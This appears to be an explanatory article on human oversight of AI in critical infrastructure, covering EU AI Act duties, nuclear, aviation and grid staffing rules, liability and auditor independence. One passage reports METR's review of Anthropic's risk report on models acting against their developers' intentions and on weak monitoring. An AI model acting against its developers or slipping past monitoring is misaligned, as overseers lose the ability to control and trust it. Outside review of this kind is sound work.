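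The same regulation narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify. The rules would therefore cover software that shuts a valve when the pressure becomes dangerous, but normally not software that schedules a water company's pumps to save electricity. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety always qualifies, so a supplier cannot escape the rules just by describing its product as an efficiency tool.

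The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes them as a "narrow gateway", because an infrastructure system must meet several conditions at once to count as high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

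The high-risk duties will not apply to a system that a supplier lawfully puts on the market before 2 December 2027, unless its design later changes significantly. The supplier can keep selling new units of the same model. This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns, including ones that would improve safety. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

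Among AI systems covered by the Annex III rules, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems before sale, according to the introductory text of the EU regulation. Developers of the infrastructure systems listed in Annex III assess their own products. A national authority can investigate later, but these rules don't require independent approval first.

### The EU's two-person rule

The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

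EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Some uses where a false match could do the most harm may therefore be exempt.

The Act's introductory text, also published by Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system. "Separately" suggests that each person should make their own comparison, but Article 14 does not require the second to be unaware of the first one's verdict. Both also start from a match that the machine has proposed, which primes even a careful pair to accept it. They could reduce this influence if each tried to pick the person out of several similar faces without knowing which one the system chose.

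The Act requires human oversight for power, water and the other infrastructure uses but doesn't specify how many people must provide it, so one competent operator with a working stop button could be enough.

### Nuclear, aviation and grid regulators

U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules have long required a licensed senior operator in the control room of a running reactor and another licensed operator at the controls, whether or not the plant uses AI. The rules do not require both operators to approve each action. The NRC has been rewriting many of its rules since a presidential order in 2025, so these staffing requirements may not apply to every new design.

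The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) distinguishes levels of autonomy, from machines that give a person information to machines that decide without human intervention. The commission expects to scrutinise the more autonomous systems more closely. The plan covers the commission's own preparation and sets no binding limits on AI.

In Europe, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk duties into account when it writes aviation rules, but those duties do not apply directly to aircraft. EASA distinguishes between AI that assists people, AI that works in a team with them and more autonomous systems, and has concentrated its guidance on the first two. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use. Fixed AI is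 easier to approve because the version used in flight is the same one that inspectors tested.

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires certified operators in important control-room posts. Its standards also cover the automatic disconnection of customers when the grid's frequency falls. Certification is a qualification and does not add a second check, so a certified operator can act on an AI recommendation without asking a colleague unless the company's own rules require it.

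| Rule or guidance | What it covers | People required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general oversight duty | High-risk AI, including infrastructure safety components | Human oversight, no set number | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| EU AI Act, biometric rule | Remote biometric identification | Two people confirm each match, with exemptions | From 2 December 2027 |
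| CISA guidance | AI in operational technology | A person involved in critical decisions | Voluntary |
| NRC staffing rules | Running nuclear reactors | Two licensed people present | Long-standing, but under revision; not specific to AI |
| NERC standards | Grid control rooms | Certified operators | Binding; not specific to AI |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most capable AI | Outside auditors | Annual audits from 2028 |

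### The case for adopting AI faster

Operators have good reasons not to wait for perfect verification. An AI system can monitor thousands of sensors continuously and may detect a failing part weeks before a person would. In a fictional example from CISA, a company considering AI for its generators aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. These figures are not measured results, but they indicate what a successful system might be worth.

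Requiring a person to approve every defensive action could let a cyberattack succeed if the attack takes only seconds. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, argues that attackers now use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. The group drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, and wants the US government to help operators use AI in their own defences.

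Delaying an AI system can also leave people relying on something more dangerous. If Waymo's figures are right, a state that kept Waymo's cars off all its roads until they could handle every construction site would have more injuries on those roads. An operator needs to compare the AI and its safeguards with the current arrangement, which also has errors.

Pendleton and colleagues do not deny these benefits, but they argue that AI is spreading through US infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard it. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. AI and infrastructure also depend on each other, because AI needs power, water, data centres and telecommunications. If a grid operator relied on remote AI to restore power, a blackout might cut off its access to the AI.

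Their strongest argument is that as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to intervene or reverse course, and removing AI from a system built around it will cost more each year. They therefore want safeguards now, while companies are still investing and can change their designs. In an earlier article, *From Code to Concrete*, one of the three, Kolasky, called for stress tests to make sure that one failure in the infrastructure behind AI does not spread to the rest.

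An operator may still need a way to run without AI, even if AI makes fewer errors than people. Lee asks what would happen if an AI supplier went out of business overnight. A company could test its fallback by switching off the AI during a quiet period, with the older controls ready, and seeing whether staff can keep the plant running.

### Outside review of a developer's claims

An infrastructure product may be built on another company's general model, so its safety can depend partly on claims that the product's maker cannot test. On 20 October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of one such claim. Anthropic had said that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions.

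METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. Those abilities are growing, so this reason for confidence may not last. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) wrote that examples withheld from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who had read only the public report would probably have been more reassured. METR could publish its criticism but had no legal power to stop the company from releasing a model.

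Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster (July 2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirement applies to the company that develops the model, and an audit of the model cannot establish whether a water company has connected it to the right valves, set sensible limits or trained its night staff.

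### Access, expertise and liability

Auditors often depend on the company they are auditing for evidence. The amended AI Act partly addresses this by requiring suppliers of AI models and components to agree in writing to give the maker of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs to comply. Free, open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models are exempt. The EU's AI Office can also order companies to give it access to their systems, and can appoint independent auditors. But its powers mainly cover products whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer, so a specialist company that builds a grid controller on someone else's model would normally answer to a national authority.

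Verification also needs people who understand both the equipment and the AI, and automation can reduce their number. Price (2026) warns in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that training for essential jobs could collapse if employers assume that permanent automation is close. The shortage would appear just when the AI failed and experienced staff were needed. CISA likewise warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need during an outage.

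The EU has softened its general duty on staff knowledge of AI. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 14 still requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, although McClune objects that nobody has said exactly who should oversee these systems or how authorities will enforce the requirement. McClune also describes companies that let senior staff go and then rehired them as contractors, often at a higher rate, to supervise the software that replaced them.

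Responsibility can become unclear when several companies contribute to one decision. Suppose a utility's controller opens the wrong circuit breaker. One company supplied the controller, another developed the model it uses, and a contractor installed it. The utility may blame the model, the model's developer may blame the way the contractor connected it, and the contractor may say the utility ignored a warning. CISA recommends agreeing on everyone's responsibilities in advance. A contract can settle who pays whom among these companies, but the customers who lost power are not parties to it.

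A revised EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, as they are for other products. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers injuries and damage to private property, but not the income a shop loses in a blackout. For that loss, the owner has to rely on other law or on insurance.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor chosen and paid by a company may fear losing the contract after a critical report. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment in which some plants were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors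 remeasured some of the emissions to check their work.

The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited reduced their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. It is still strong evidence that the usual arrangement had let auditors report what their clients wanted.

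A regulator could try the same approach with AI by charging developers and utilities a levy, assigning the auditors itself and repeating a sample of their tests. But repeating a test of an AI system is much harder than remeasuring smoke from a chimney, because the regulator would need the same version of the model, a realistic copy of the equipment it controls, and its own experts to judge the result.
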